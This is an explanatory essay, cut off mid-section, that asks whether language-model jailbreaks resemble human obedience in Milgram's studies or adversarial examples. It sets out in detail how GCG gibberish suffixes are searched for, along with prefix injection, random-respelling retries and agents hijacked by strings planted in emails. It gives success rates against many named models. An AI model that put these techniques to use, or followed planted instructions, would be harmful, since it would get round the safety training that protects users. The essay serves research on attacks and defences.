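# Gibberish adversarial suffixes and the comparison of jailbreaks with human moral lapses

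## Two explanations of why safety training gives way

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to hold conversations and refuse dangerous requests. Users have found many wordings that get round this training. Some are tricks that con artists also use on people, such as claiming to be a professional or giving a respectable reason for a harmful request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that nonsense can work too. The researchers used a computer search to find strings of characters that make little sense to a reader. When they added these strings to the end of harmful requests, the assistants gave answers they would otherwise have withheld.

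Such a string is hard to reconcile with one natural explanation of these failures, which compares the model to a decent person who does something wrong because someone in charge insisted. A rival explanation compares the failures to those of a vision system that reports an ostrich in a doctored image that contains none. The first explanation draws on experiments in social psychology, and the second on experiments in machine learning.

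### How a chat model learns to refuse, and how the refusal fails

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Zou and colleagues describe a model as a mapping from a sequence of tokens to a probability for every possible next token. They write the probability of token $x_{n+1}$ given the $n$ tokens before it as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. To write a reply, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. A refusal is therefore one of very many possible continuations. The opening words of a reply matter a lot because they change the probabilities of all the words after them.

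A chat application places the user's message inside a template, which usually contains instructions from the developer and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The user can write anything in the message but cannot change the template.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model trained only on internet text follows instructions poorly, because such text contains few pairs of instructions and answers, and that it reproduces the bias and profanity of its sources. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on tasks that come with instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes it towards replies that human raters prefer. Most refusals come from the second, because raters mark down harmful answers. Safety training of this sort makes a refusal the probable continuation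 of a certain range of requests, but it doesn't give the model a rule that every reply has to satisfy.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safety training taught it to refuse. In an early example mentioned by Carlini and colleagues, users told ChatGPT that they were studying the harms of language models and needed examples of what a model should not say. *Jailbroken* (2023) offers an influential explanation of why jailbreaks work, based on two weaknesses. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions as well as to be safe, and they penalise it for refusing harmless instructions, so an attacker can make the two aims conflict. In an attack called prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Absolutely!". The model follows this harmless instruction and is then unlikely to continue with a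 refusal. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) says that a label such as "for educational purposes" exploits the same conflict. The second weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language and reasoning from an enormous body of text and learns to refuse from a much smaller one, so it can understand kinds of input on which it never learned to refuse.

These weaknesses do not correspond exactly to either the human comparison or its rival. A person might accept "for educational purposes" as an excuse. The instruction to start with "Absolutely!" exploits the same competing objectives, but it gives a person no reason to change their mind.

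Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers when the attack is applied. Zou and colleagues tested models from 2023 and reported 99 out of 100 against Vicuna, an open model whose internals they could inspect, up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% against Claude. These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers gave a model the same harmful requests several times without altering them. The success rate was 100% when their check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a second model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal reading by hand. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons between attacks, or between models, use measurements of different things.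 The same problem affects any attempt to show which part of a prompt causes a jailbreak, since half the effect may be there with no attack at all.

### Situational override

The human side of the comparison comes mostly from one experiment. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, supposedly for a study of memory at Yale University. He paid them $4.50 for turning up, whether or not they finished. A rigged draw made each volunteer the "teacher" and an accomplice of Milgram's the "learner", who sat strapped to a chair in the next room. The teacher read out word pairs and gave the learner an electric shock for each mistake, moving up one switch each time on a panel of 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after 315 volts and then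 fell silent.

When a volunteer hesitated or objected, the experimenter used up to four standard replies in a fixed order, which escalated from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". He could not enforce any of them. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the outcome, and on average they expected 1.2% of people to reach the last switch. In fact, 26 of the 40 volunteers did, and the other 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts.

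The obedient volunteers had not stopped believing that it was wrong to hurt people. Many of them sweated, trembled, stuttered or laughed uncontrollably, and some called the procedure senseless while they carried on with it. Milgram concluded from their remarks that they were often "acting against their own values". This is situational override, in which a person acts against a norm they still hold because of pressure in the situation. The override explanation of jailbreaks holds that safety training gives a model something like a norm and that a jailbreak supplies the pressure to act against it. Milgram traced his volunteers' distress to a clash between two learned dispositions, one against harming people and one in favour of obeying legitimate authority, and *Jailbroken* describes a similar clash between safety and helpfulness.

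Psychologists still disagree about what the pressure in Milgram's laboratory was. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, note that Milgram ran some 30 variants of the study, in which anywhere from none to nearly all of the participants went to 450 volts, and that most people stopped short overall. They also note that appealing to the needs of the experiment tended to work, while the direct order given last was typically refused. In their view, the volunteers were helping more than obeying, because they identified with the experimenter's scientific cause and came to think the shocks served it. There is some evidence for this, though it is not strong. The restaging study *Shock Treatment* reports that when present-day observers read descriptions of the variants and estimated how far each would lead people to identify with the experimenter, their estimates rose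 and fell with the obedience Milgram had recorded. It also acknowledges that these after-the-fact estimates cannot settle the question, because Milgram never measured identification. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested the idea directly with an online stand-in for the shock procedure. People persisted longer for the sake of neuroscience than for social science in two studies, but not in a third.

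Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend a view close to Milgram's later one, that people under authority come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. They argue that the last order failed because it broke a promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. They cite a recent experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the study was openly commercial market testing. In their own shortened version of the procedure, which stops at 150 volts, 36 of 40 participants went all the way, compared with 31 of 40 among those who first taught the learner the material, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also discuss a third account, in which people carry on because stopping means being rude to the experimenter's face. Across Milgram's conditions, completion averaged about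 55% where stopping required such a confrontation and about 11% where it did not.

The most damaging criticism comes from Lönnqvist (2026). *Manufacturing Pessimism* draws on archival work to argue that Milgram shaped both the procedure and its presentation to yield a story about obedience, and that many participants doubted the shocks were real. Someone who thinks the shocks are fake is not overriding a norm against hurting people. Milgram, however, reported in 1963 that with few exceptions his volunteers believed the shocks were real, and that they rated the last ones 13.42 on average on a 14-point pain scale. If Lönnqvist is right, the figure of 26 in 40 overstates how often people lapse. Even then, obedience varied enormously with the experimental setup, and on all three accounts of the obedience, people were responding to something they understood, whether a command, a worthy purpose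 or the prospect of an awkward scene.

### Adversarial examples

The rival explanation goes back to a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. For an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the pixel change $r$ with the smallest overall size, $\|r\|_2$, such that $f(x+r)=l$ and $x+r$ was still a valid image. They could solve this only approximately, but for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered version that the network got wrong and that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one randomly drawn set of examples, a well-known image network labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

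They called these inputs adversarial examples. A network still classified about half of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could barely read them, but it misclassified every digit that had a much fainter, carefully chosen alteration, so poor image quality alone could not explain the errors. The alterations also transferred, meaning they worked against systems they were not built for. In tests with six digit classifiers, images made to fool one caused another to err in 2% to 87% of cases, and some also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples.

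Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes it to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their inputs, an explanation that also led to a quick method for producing the examples. A later proposal by Ilyas and colleagues, summarised in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, holds that the alterations exploit patterns that do help to predict the label but that people do not notice. As evidence, a network trained only on adversarial examples did well on ordinary images. A quirk of a trained network may therefore reflect a real regularity in the data rather than a random defect.

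The adversarial-example explanation says that a jailbreak exploits a quirk of this kind and has no counterpart in the situations that influence people. Carlini and colleagues make this distinction when they contrast their own optimised inputs, which need not mean anything, with "social engineering" attacks that trick a model into playing a harmful role. The term "adversarial example" applies a little more loosely to text than to images. In the strict sense, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) spells out, an adversarial example looks natural and differs only minutely from the original, but anyone can see a line of gibberish at the end of a question. In both cases, though, the alteration gives a person no reason to judge the input differently, and the machine's response still changes.

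### The argument from gibberish

The argument against the override explanation uses two terms. An optimised suffix is a string found by automated search that an attacker appends to a request so that the model complies. Most of the suffixes studied come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method of Zou and colleagues. A cue is the part of an input that a human reader would recognise as a reason or a pressure to comply.

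1. An optimised suffix carries no cue.
2. Situational override works through cues.
3. So an optimised suffix has no human situational counterpart.
4. So many jailbreaks are adversarial-example failures.

Premise 1 is about human readers because a cue is defined in terms of them. It would still hold if the string turned out to mean something to the model, although that would help a defender of the override explanation. Premise 2 rests on experiments like Milgram's, and step 3 follows from premises 1 and 2.

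Step 4 is a claim about numbers, whereas the first three steps concern one type of input and would be just as true if optimised suffixes made up one jailbreak in ten thousand. Supporting the word "many" requires collecting jailbreaks, deciding which of them resemble the suffixes in the relevant respect, and counting those. Step 4 also relies on the assumption that a jailbreak without a human counterpart must be an adversarial example. Mismatched generalisation suggests that it could instead be an ordinary request that needs no optimisation, in a format that safety training never covered.

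### What counts as a human counterpart

Counting the attacks that have a human situational counterpart requires a definition that can be applied to one attack at a time. The working definition here has three parts, and an attack must meet all of them.

1. The input contains a cue.
2. The effect depends on the cue. It survives rewording that keeps the cue, and it disappears when only the cue is removed.
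3. People's own norms give way to the same kind of cue.

Some users claim to be researchers collecting examples of harmful text. Reading the prompt is enough to see that this claim is a cue, so the attack passes the first test. The second test requires an experiment. The experimenter would rephrase the claim in several ways and check that the model still complies, then remove only the claim, keeping the request and preferably the length and tone the same, and check that the model refuses again. The number of attempts and the grading method must stay the same throughout. Otherwise, an apparent effect of the cue could come from repeated attempts, which can also succeed with unaltered requests.

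The second test is needed because a prompt can contain a cue that has no effect. A jailbreak might open with a moving story but succeed because of its odd formatting, in which case it belongs in the same category as the gibberish suffixes.

For the third test, the evidence has to come from people. Milgram's experiment gives some support in the researcher's case, since an appeal to the needs of a scientific study kept his volunteers going. But a man in a technician's coat made that appeal in person, and a typed sentence from a stranger is a weaker cue. Whether the two are close enough to count as "the same kind of cue" is a matter of judgement, and a strict reader will find fewer human counterparts than a lenient one. The test compares only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't require a model to undergo anything like the volunteers' distress, and it leaves open whether the same process produces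 the behaviour in both.

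## Search experiments that produce gibberish suffixes

The first premise of the argument from gibberish, that an optimised suffix carries no cue, seems plausible mostly because of how a computer finds the suffix. GCG usually starts from a row of exclamation marks and swaps one token at a time, keeping the swaps that make a compliant answer more probable. Nobody writes the resulting string, and the procedure never checks whether a person could read it.

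### What the search aims for

An attacker could search for a string that makes the model produce one particular harmful text, word for word. Zou and colleagues did this as a side experiment, but they argue against it as a general goal because a request has many possible answers, and the model may assign some of them a higher probability than the one the attacker picked. A fixed answer also ties the string to a single request, and they wanted strings that would work for many.

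Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a chosen opening. If the request is for a threatening letter, the target is something like "Sure, here is a threatening letter", and the search does not specify the rest. This works because a reply that begins this way seldom turns into a refusal. Prefix injection relies on the same tendency, but the user asks for the opening in plain English. GCG can use any string that makes the opening probable, even if the string doesn't ask for anything.

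The target repeats the request because a target of just "Sure" would let the search succeed with text that replaces the request with a harmless one, such as asking for a joke.

The search needs a number to improve, which Zou and colleagues call the loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

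Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input (the template, the request and the suffix) and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the $H$-token target opening. The search can change only the suffix, which is 20 tokens long in the standard set-up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the target opening a probability of 0.001 while the suffix is still a row of exclamation marks. The loss is about 6.9, using natural logarithms. After some swaps, the probability might be 0.01, with a loss of 4.6. If the search raises it to 0.5, the loss is 0.7, and a model that picks tokens according to their probabilities will begin with the target opening about half the time.

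### How it picks the next swap

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token. Running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long, so GCG first estimates which changes will help, then checks some of them.

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss, which estimates how the loss would change for every possible swap at every position in the suffix.
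2. For each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. It draws 512 single swaps at random from these shortlists and runs the model on each resulting input, which gives the exact loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from the new suffix.

A gradient describes the effect of small continuous changes, but a token is either present or absent. GCG therefore represents each token as a list of numbers as long as the vocabulary, with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. It then treats these numbers as if they could vary smoothly and calculates how the loss would respond to a little more of some other token. This is only an approximation, so the exact check in the third step matters. Computing the gradient also requires access to the model's internals, so an attacker can run GCG only on an open model and must hope that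 the suffix transfers to closed ones.

The standard run evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidate inputs to attack a single request. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) timed this at 49 minutes on one graphics card for a small open model, Llama-2-7B.

They also found that the gradient was surprisingly poor at predicting how much a swap would change the loss. They ranked shortlisted swaps by the gradient's estimate and by the true change in loss, and the agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. They tested only shortlisted tokens, so the shortlist itself could still be better than a random choice of tokens.

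Another experiment suggests that the gradient's shortlist may not be much better than a random one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GCG on AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email. GCG searched for strings that, when planted in an email or a file, make an agent carry out the attacker's instruction. With random tokens in place of the gradient's shortlist, and the same exact check, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. The test used one small model, and hijacking an agent is different from overcoming a refusal. Still, much of GCG's power seems to come from trying a very large number of strings and keeping the best.

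### No term for meaning

The loss measures only how probable the suffix makes the target opening, so a moving plea and a line of broken computer code get the same loss if they make the opening equally probable. The loss has no term for grammar, sense or persuasiveness, and no human judges the suffixes during the search. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{90}$ different strings of 20 tokens, and very few of them make sense, so a search that doesn't favor sensible strings will nearly always produce gibberish.

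The loss doesn't penalize meaning either. If a word works because of what it means, the search will keep it, so the procedure alone can't prove that the finished string means nothing to the model.

Other automated searches produce readable text because they propose candidates differently. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a second language model writes the candidate prompts and revises them after seeing how the target responds. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP and GCG on the same agent task. GCG surrounded the attacker's instruction with noise, while TAP produced a fake high-priority order from an administrator. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP hijacked the agent in about 45% of attempts and GCG in about 24%. An automated search can therefore produce an attack with an obvious human counterpart, so not every machine-made jailbreak should count as an adversarial example.

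*GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) makes a similar comparison for refusals, using a genetic search that mutates and recombines strings, keeps the fittest and needs no gradient. The small model Llama-3.2-3B answered 5.96% of harmful requests with no suffix, 11.96% with meaningless suffixes and 19.6% with meaningful ones. A second model, Qwen2.5-3B, complied with 92.88% of the requests with no suffix, so the search had little room to raise the rate.

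### Why a low loss can still fail

A suffix with a low GCG loss doesn't always work as a jailbreak. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) traced many of these failures to the first token of the reply. The loss is a sum over all the tokens in the target opening, so it can be low even when the suffix leaves the first token unlikely.

Suppose GCG is comparing two suffixes for a five-token target opening that starts with "Sure". With suffix A, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the other four 0.99, so the whole opening has a probability of 0.048 and a loss of 3.0. With suffix B, the first token gets 0.6 and the others 0.5 each, so the whole opening has a probability of 0.0375 and a loss of 3.3. GCG would choose A because its loss is lower. But the model will usually start with "Sure" if given B, whereas with A it will almost certainly start with some other word, probably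 "Sorry", and then refuse.

Because the string with the lowest loss was an unreliable choice, Liao and Sun kept and tested every string that GCG tried. On 30 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, the string with the lowest loss worked for 20% of the requests, and at least one string worked for 77%. For each request with at least one working string, they found about 12,000 different working strings on average. On Vicuna-7B, an open model with weaker safeguards, the average was about 46,000.

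These counts fit the adversarial-example explanation well. If a jailbreak needed a good reason or a forceful order, one would not expect thousands of gibberish strings to work for a single request. The counts also suggest that blocking individual strings is hopeless as a defence, though filters that look for improbable text catch many of these suffixes.

### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues wrote 500 harmful instructions, a set called AdvBench that later studies often reuse. GCG searched for a separate suffix for each of the first 100 instructions and succeeded with 99 on Vicuna and 56 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older search method, succeeded with 95 on Vicuna and 45 on Llama-2. At each step, AutoPrompt tries replacements at only one preselected position, whereas GCG considers all positions. The difference was larger in a harder side experiment, where the model had to produce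 an exact harmful string. With Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 88% of these strings and AutoPrompt on 25%.

The researchers then looked for a single suffix that would work on many requests. The program adds together the losses for several requests and chooses the swaps that lower the total, bringing in a new request only once the current suffix works on the earlier ones. A suffix built this way from 25 requests worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84 of 100 to Llama-2. Oddly, this shared suffix did much better on Llama-2 than the suffixes that GCG had tailored to individual requests. Explaining why some suffixes work so broadly requires looking at the model's internal activations, but the result already counts against reading a suffix as a reason specific to the request, since an excuse for one harmful request usually makes little sense attached to another.

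To attack closed models, the researchers summed the losses from several open models and sent the resulting suffixes to the closed ones. The headline success rates were 84% for the GPT models and 2.1% for Claude, but the detailed results varied more between models. GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of 388 requests, GPT-4 with 46.9% and Google's PaLM-2 with 66%. The 2.1% is for Claude 2, while Claude 1 complied with 47.9%.

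All of these figures count a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked, and PaLM-2 also got eight chances to reply to each prompt. The best single suffix succeeded 47.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the requests alone. The suffixes did more than ask for a compliant opening, since adding a plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" raised the success rate of the requests alone to only 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and 13.1% on GPT-4.

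Zou and colleagues suspected that the rate on GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it a rough copy. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer best between a model and its copies. The researchers also noticed that searching for longer could hurt transfer, which improved over the first half of a run and then declined while the loss kept falling slightly, as if the string had become too closely adapted to the models used to build it.

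The wording of the requests also mattered. One of the researchers spent at most thirty seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. A suffix's measured success rate therefore applies only to the particular phrasings it was tested with.

### Newer, larger and reasoning models

Later studies of open models agree that GCG still works on many of them, but on few other models. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, attacked five models of about the same size and got success rates of 11% on an early DeepSeek model, 40% on Llama-2, 45% on Qwen2.5, 91% on Vicuna and 94% on Mistral. They also found that the strings can work when placed before the request. Optimising them for that position raised the success rate from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5 but lowered it from 94% to 71% on Mistral.

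Li and colleagues tested models released up to February 2026 in a revised version of their study. Using 64 candidates per step instead of 512, ordinary GCG scored between 47.7% on Qwen3-4B and 80.6% on Google's Gemma-3-4B. It scored 77.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, the most recent model. Newer models are therefore not automatically safe from the attack, at least when they are small and open.

Reported success rates against Llama-2-7B vary widely. Zou and colleagues report 56%, Li and colleagues 58%, Eddoubi and colleagues 40%, and Liao and Sun 20%, while *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 9%. These studies used different requests, search budgets and ways of deciding what counts as an answer. Li and colleagues, for instance, tried the ten best strings for each request, took the highest score and averaged partial scores for harmfulness, so their 58% isn't quite the share of requests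 that succeeded.

The results differ even more for Meta's next generation. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports 5% for Llama-3-8B at the full search budget and 77% for Mistral under the same conditions, and attributes the difference to Llama-3's safety training. Li and colleagues report 64.5% for Llama-3.1-8B with an eighth of the budget. The two Llama models are closely related, so the gap between their results probably comes from the scoring and the set-up. Because Llama-3.1's software did not split the usual exclamation marks into tokens properly, Li and colleagues started the search from the word "Sure!" repeated ten times, which was already related to the target.

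Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, argue that larger models resist these attacks better, and suggest that they are harder to search. The attacks succeeded 62.6% of the time on a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 39.9% on one with a billion and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion. The evidence that size explains the difference is thin, because the three models come from different developers with different safety training, and GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers. The search was also small, with 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 evaluations, and a bigger model might need a longer search.

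In the same study, the measured success rate depended on how refusals were detected. When Tan and colleagues counted every reply without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, the smallest model's rate rose from 62.6% to 93.3%. They also tested requests for harmful code, and GPT-OSS-20B complied with 12.3% of them.

The evidence on reasoning is better because Li and colleagues compared the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, GCG still succeeded 30.5% of the time, down from 77.9%, even though the researchers had adapted its target to this mode. One guess is that reasoning gives the model many more tokens in which to reconsider the harmful request, and a string that controls the first few words has less control over what comes after them.

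### Transfer to closed models since 2023

Most people use closed models, so the main practical question is whether suffixes built on open models also work on closed ones. The success rates have fallen a great deal. In the table's rates for Zou and colleagues, an attack counts as successful if any of several suffixes works. The other rates come from ordinary GCG in later studies.

| Study | Closed model | Success rate |
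|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 86.6% |
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-4 | 46.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | Claude 2 | 2.1% |
| Liao and Sun | GPT-3.5, early 2024 version | 12% |
| Liao and Sun | GPT-4 | 0% |
| *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* | GPT-3.5 | 15.5% |
| *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* | GPT-4 | 17% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% |
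| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 4.1% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 0% |

Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring and from counting one suffix instead of several. Part of it may come from companies responding directly to the original work, since Zou and colleagues told them about the results before publishing and expected the example prompts to stop working. The trend isn't uniform. Claude Sonnet 4 was more vulnerable to these strings in 2026 than Claude 2 had been in 2023, though the 2026 strings were built on a different open model.

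Hofer and colleagues found the same pattern with hijacked agents. They built their strings on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models without further search. Larger Qwen models followed the planted instruction in 22% to 36% of attempts. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in under 2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in at most 7.7%. These rates overstate the attack's strength, because the researchers used only strings that had already worked on the original model.

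Transfer between open models is also uneven. Eddoubi and colleagues found that strings from the other four models worked on Vicuna for 52% to 73% of requests but on Llama-2 for only 0% to 1%, even when they counted a success if the string worked either before or after the request. Vicuna may be easy to attack with almost anything. Szegedy and colleagues found a similarly wide spread in transfer rates among their digit classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) links the chance of transfer to how much a suffix shifts a model's internal activations.

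This unevenness is mild evidence for the adversarial-example explanation. An order or an excuse in plain English should have some effect on any model that reads English, whereas a quirk of one network should be shared by related networks and be weaker or absent in others. But a suffix can also fail on a closed model for other reasons. The developer may have trained the model on published suffixes, or may screen messages before they reach it, as Zou and colleagues suspected for Claude's chat interface.

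No preprint seems to test optimised suffixes on a closed model released in 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) does cover recent models, using four families of jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests. It concludes that all three models tested resist most attacks, that adaptive attacks account for most of the remaining successes, and that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion. How well gibberish now works against the best closed models is therefore unknown. Results on models from 2025 suggest that strings optimised on small open models have little effect on them. Those results don't show what a search could achieve with access to a leading model's internals, which only its developer has.

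### Images, trained generators and random respelling

GCG is the best-studied attack without an evident cue, but there are others, and any count of jailbreaks has to include them.

Some chat models accept images as well as text, and an attacker can search for small changes to an image that make a harmful reply more probable. This is easier than searching for text. A pixel's brightness can change by tiny amounts, so the program can follow the gradient directly instead of guessing at whole-token swaps, and an image has far more values to adjust than a suffix has tokens. Zou and colleagues note that Carlini and colleagues often needed to specify only the first token of the reply when attacking such models. They also report that attacks on text become almost trivial if the attacker can adjust the continuous numbers into which a model converts its tokens, although an ordinary user can't send such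 numbers. Both results suggest that some of text models' apparent resistance comes from the difficulty of searching through words rather than from better safety training. Altered images also fit the strict definition of an adversarial example better than suffixes do.

Liao and Sun trained a language model to generate suffixes directly, using the working strings that GCG had found for 318 harmful requests. The generator produces 200 suffixes for a request in about four seconds, while GCG needs many minutes to find one. For 99 of 100 test requests, at least one of the 200 suffixes worked against Llama-2, including requests on which GCG's search had failed completely. The generator's suffixes did not overlap with those from the search, so it had evidently learned some regularity in what works. This counts against the idea that the suffixes are isolated accidents, and it recalls the view that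 adversarial examples reflect real patterns that people don't notice.

The 99% is the share of requests for which at least one of the 200 suffixes worked. On average, only 11 of the 200 worked for a given request, so any single suffix usually failed. Against closed models, the generator reached 99% on the early 2024 version of GPT-3.5, using 200 suffixes with a compliant opening added to each, but it never exceeded 12% on GPT-4.

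Random respelling relies on repetition even more heavily. The attacker changes the capitals or scrambles some letters at random, submits the request, and tries again with a new variation until one gets an answer. There is no gradient and no loss, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ works is

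$$1-(1-p)^{N}$$

If each attempt has a hypothetical probability $p$ of one in a thousand of succeeding, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and over 99% in 5,000. A model that refuses 999 times out of 1,000 is therefore still likely to fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

The misspellings give a human reader no reason to comply, so the attack contains no cue. It is not a clean case of an adversarial example either, because nothing is searching for a weakness in the network. It may work because safety training included few requests spelled that way, which is mismatched generalisation, or because the model's replies vary and one of them was bound to be an answer. An experimenter would have to submit the unaltered request just as many times to tell these explanations apart.

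## Tests of whether the gibberish means something to the model

An optimised suffix means nothing to a person, but it may still convey something to the model, such as a topic or a style of answer. In that case the model is responding to content that people can't see, and a defender of the override explanation might hope that this content includes a reason to comply. If the string is noise to the model as well, the jailbreak is an accident of how the network computes its output. Researchers have looked for hidden content mainly by changing the search objective and by breaking finished strings into parts.

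### Nonsense that produces a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, left out the harmful request. The whole input was a 20-token string, which GCG optimized to make a target text as probable as possible. They took 200 target texts from each of four sources: the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news titles, the first sentences of corporate emails, and the harmful strings in AdvBench, which include threats and profanity. A string succeeded only if the reply contained its target word for word.

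| Model | Wikipedia | News titles | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The harmful strings were the easiest to produce on all four models, even though developers train such models to avoid them. This is partly because GCG does better with predictable targets. The harmful strings and the Wikipedia sentences were the most predictable of the four kinds of text, and GCG succeeded on less than 3% of targets made of random tokens. It also did better with short targets. On Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on 91% of targets of up to ten tokens but under 20% of those longer than 22 tokens.

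Predictability doesn't explain everything, though. Cherepanova and Zou also gave the models a plain instruction to repeat each target, and measured how improbable the target was after each kind of input. For Llama-2-7B, the harmful strings were the least probable of the four types after the plain instruction, with an average loss of 2.5 per token, against 1.9 for the Wikipedia sentences. After the gibberish, the harmful strings were the most probable, at 0.48 against 0.60. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 8%, and a loss of 0.48 to about 62%. Comparing the losses after the two kinds of input isn't fair, because GCG had optimised the gibberish and nobody had optimised the instruction, so the change in order is more informative. Safety training seems to lower the probability of a harmful sentence when the instruction is in English, and to have no visible effect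 when the input is gibberish.

Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training may not cover inputs so far from ordinary language, a weakness that *Jailbroken* calls mismatched generalisation. Training can, however, make it harder to get a particular text from a model with gibberish. In Cherepanova and Zou's tests, gibberish made Llama-2-7B produce 66% of 60 sentences about the Harry Potter books, compared with 36% for a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. A strange input is also not enough to get a harmful reply. Models typically answer a random string of tokens by pointing out that it makes no sense, so the search has to find one of the rare strings that work.

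A long enough gibberish string can elicit a full harmful answer without any request. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) started from 100 exclamation marks and replaced one token at a time with random alternatives, keeping any change that made a harmful opening more probable. The search used no gradients and allowed up to 100,000 evaluations for each of 50 targets. It succeeded on 52% of the targets with Gemma-7B, 62% with Llama-2-7B, 64% with Qwen2.5-7B and 90% with Mistral-7B. An attack counted as a success if any reply found during the search got full marks from a judge model for both harmfulness and coherence. Earlier researchers had reached 100% on the same targets with a similar random search and far fewer evaluations, but they kept the request and added a well-written prompt. Plain language therefore makes the attack much easier, but gibberish alone can supply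 the topic.

### Keywords, filler and fragility

Some of the strings contain words related to the text they make the model produce. One that made Llama-2-7B write a sentence about Hennepin Avenue, a street in Minneapolis, contained the fragments "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". Strings for the Wikipedia targets often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", words that never appeared in the targets, and strings for the news titles sometimes contained "news" or "title". The search had apparently found words that the model associates with that kind of text. On average, only about two of a string's 20 tokens also appeared in its target, and strings that shared more tokens with their targets weren't significantly more successful.

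Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed such strings more systematically in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They used a version of GCG to find ten-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B, an open model without chat training, write exactly the same continuation as it did after an ordinary passage of text. They then deleted and replaced tokens in 208 of these strings.

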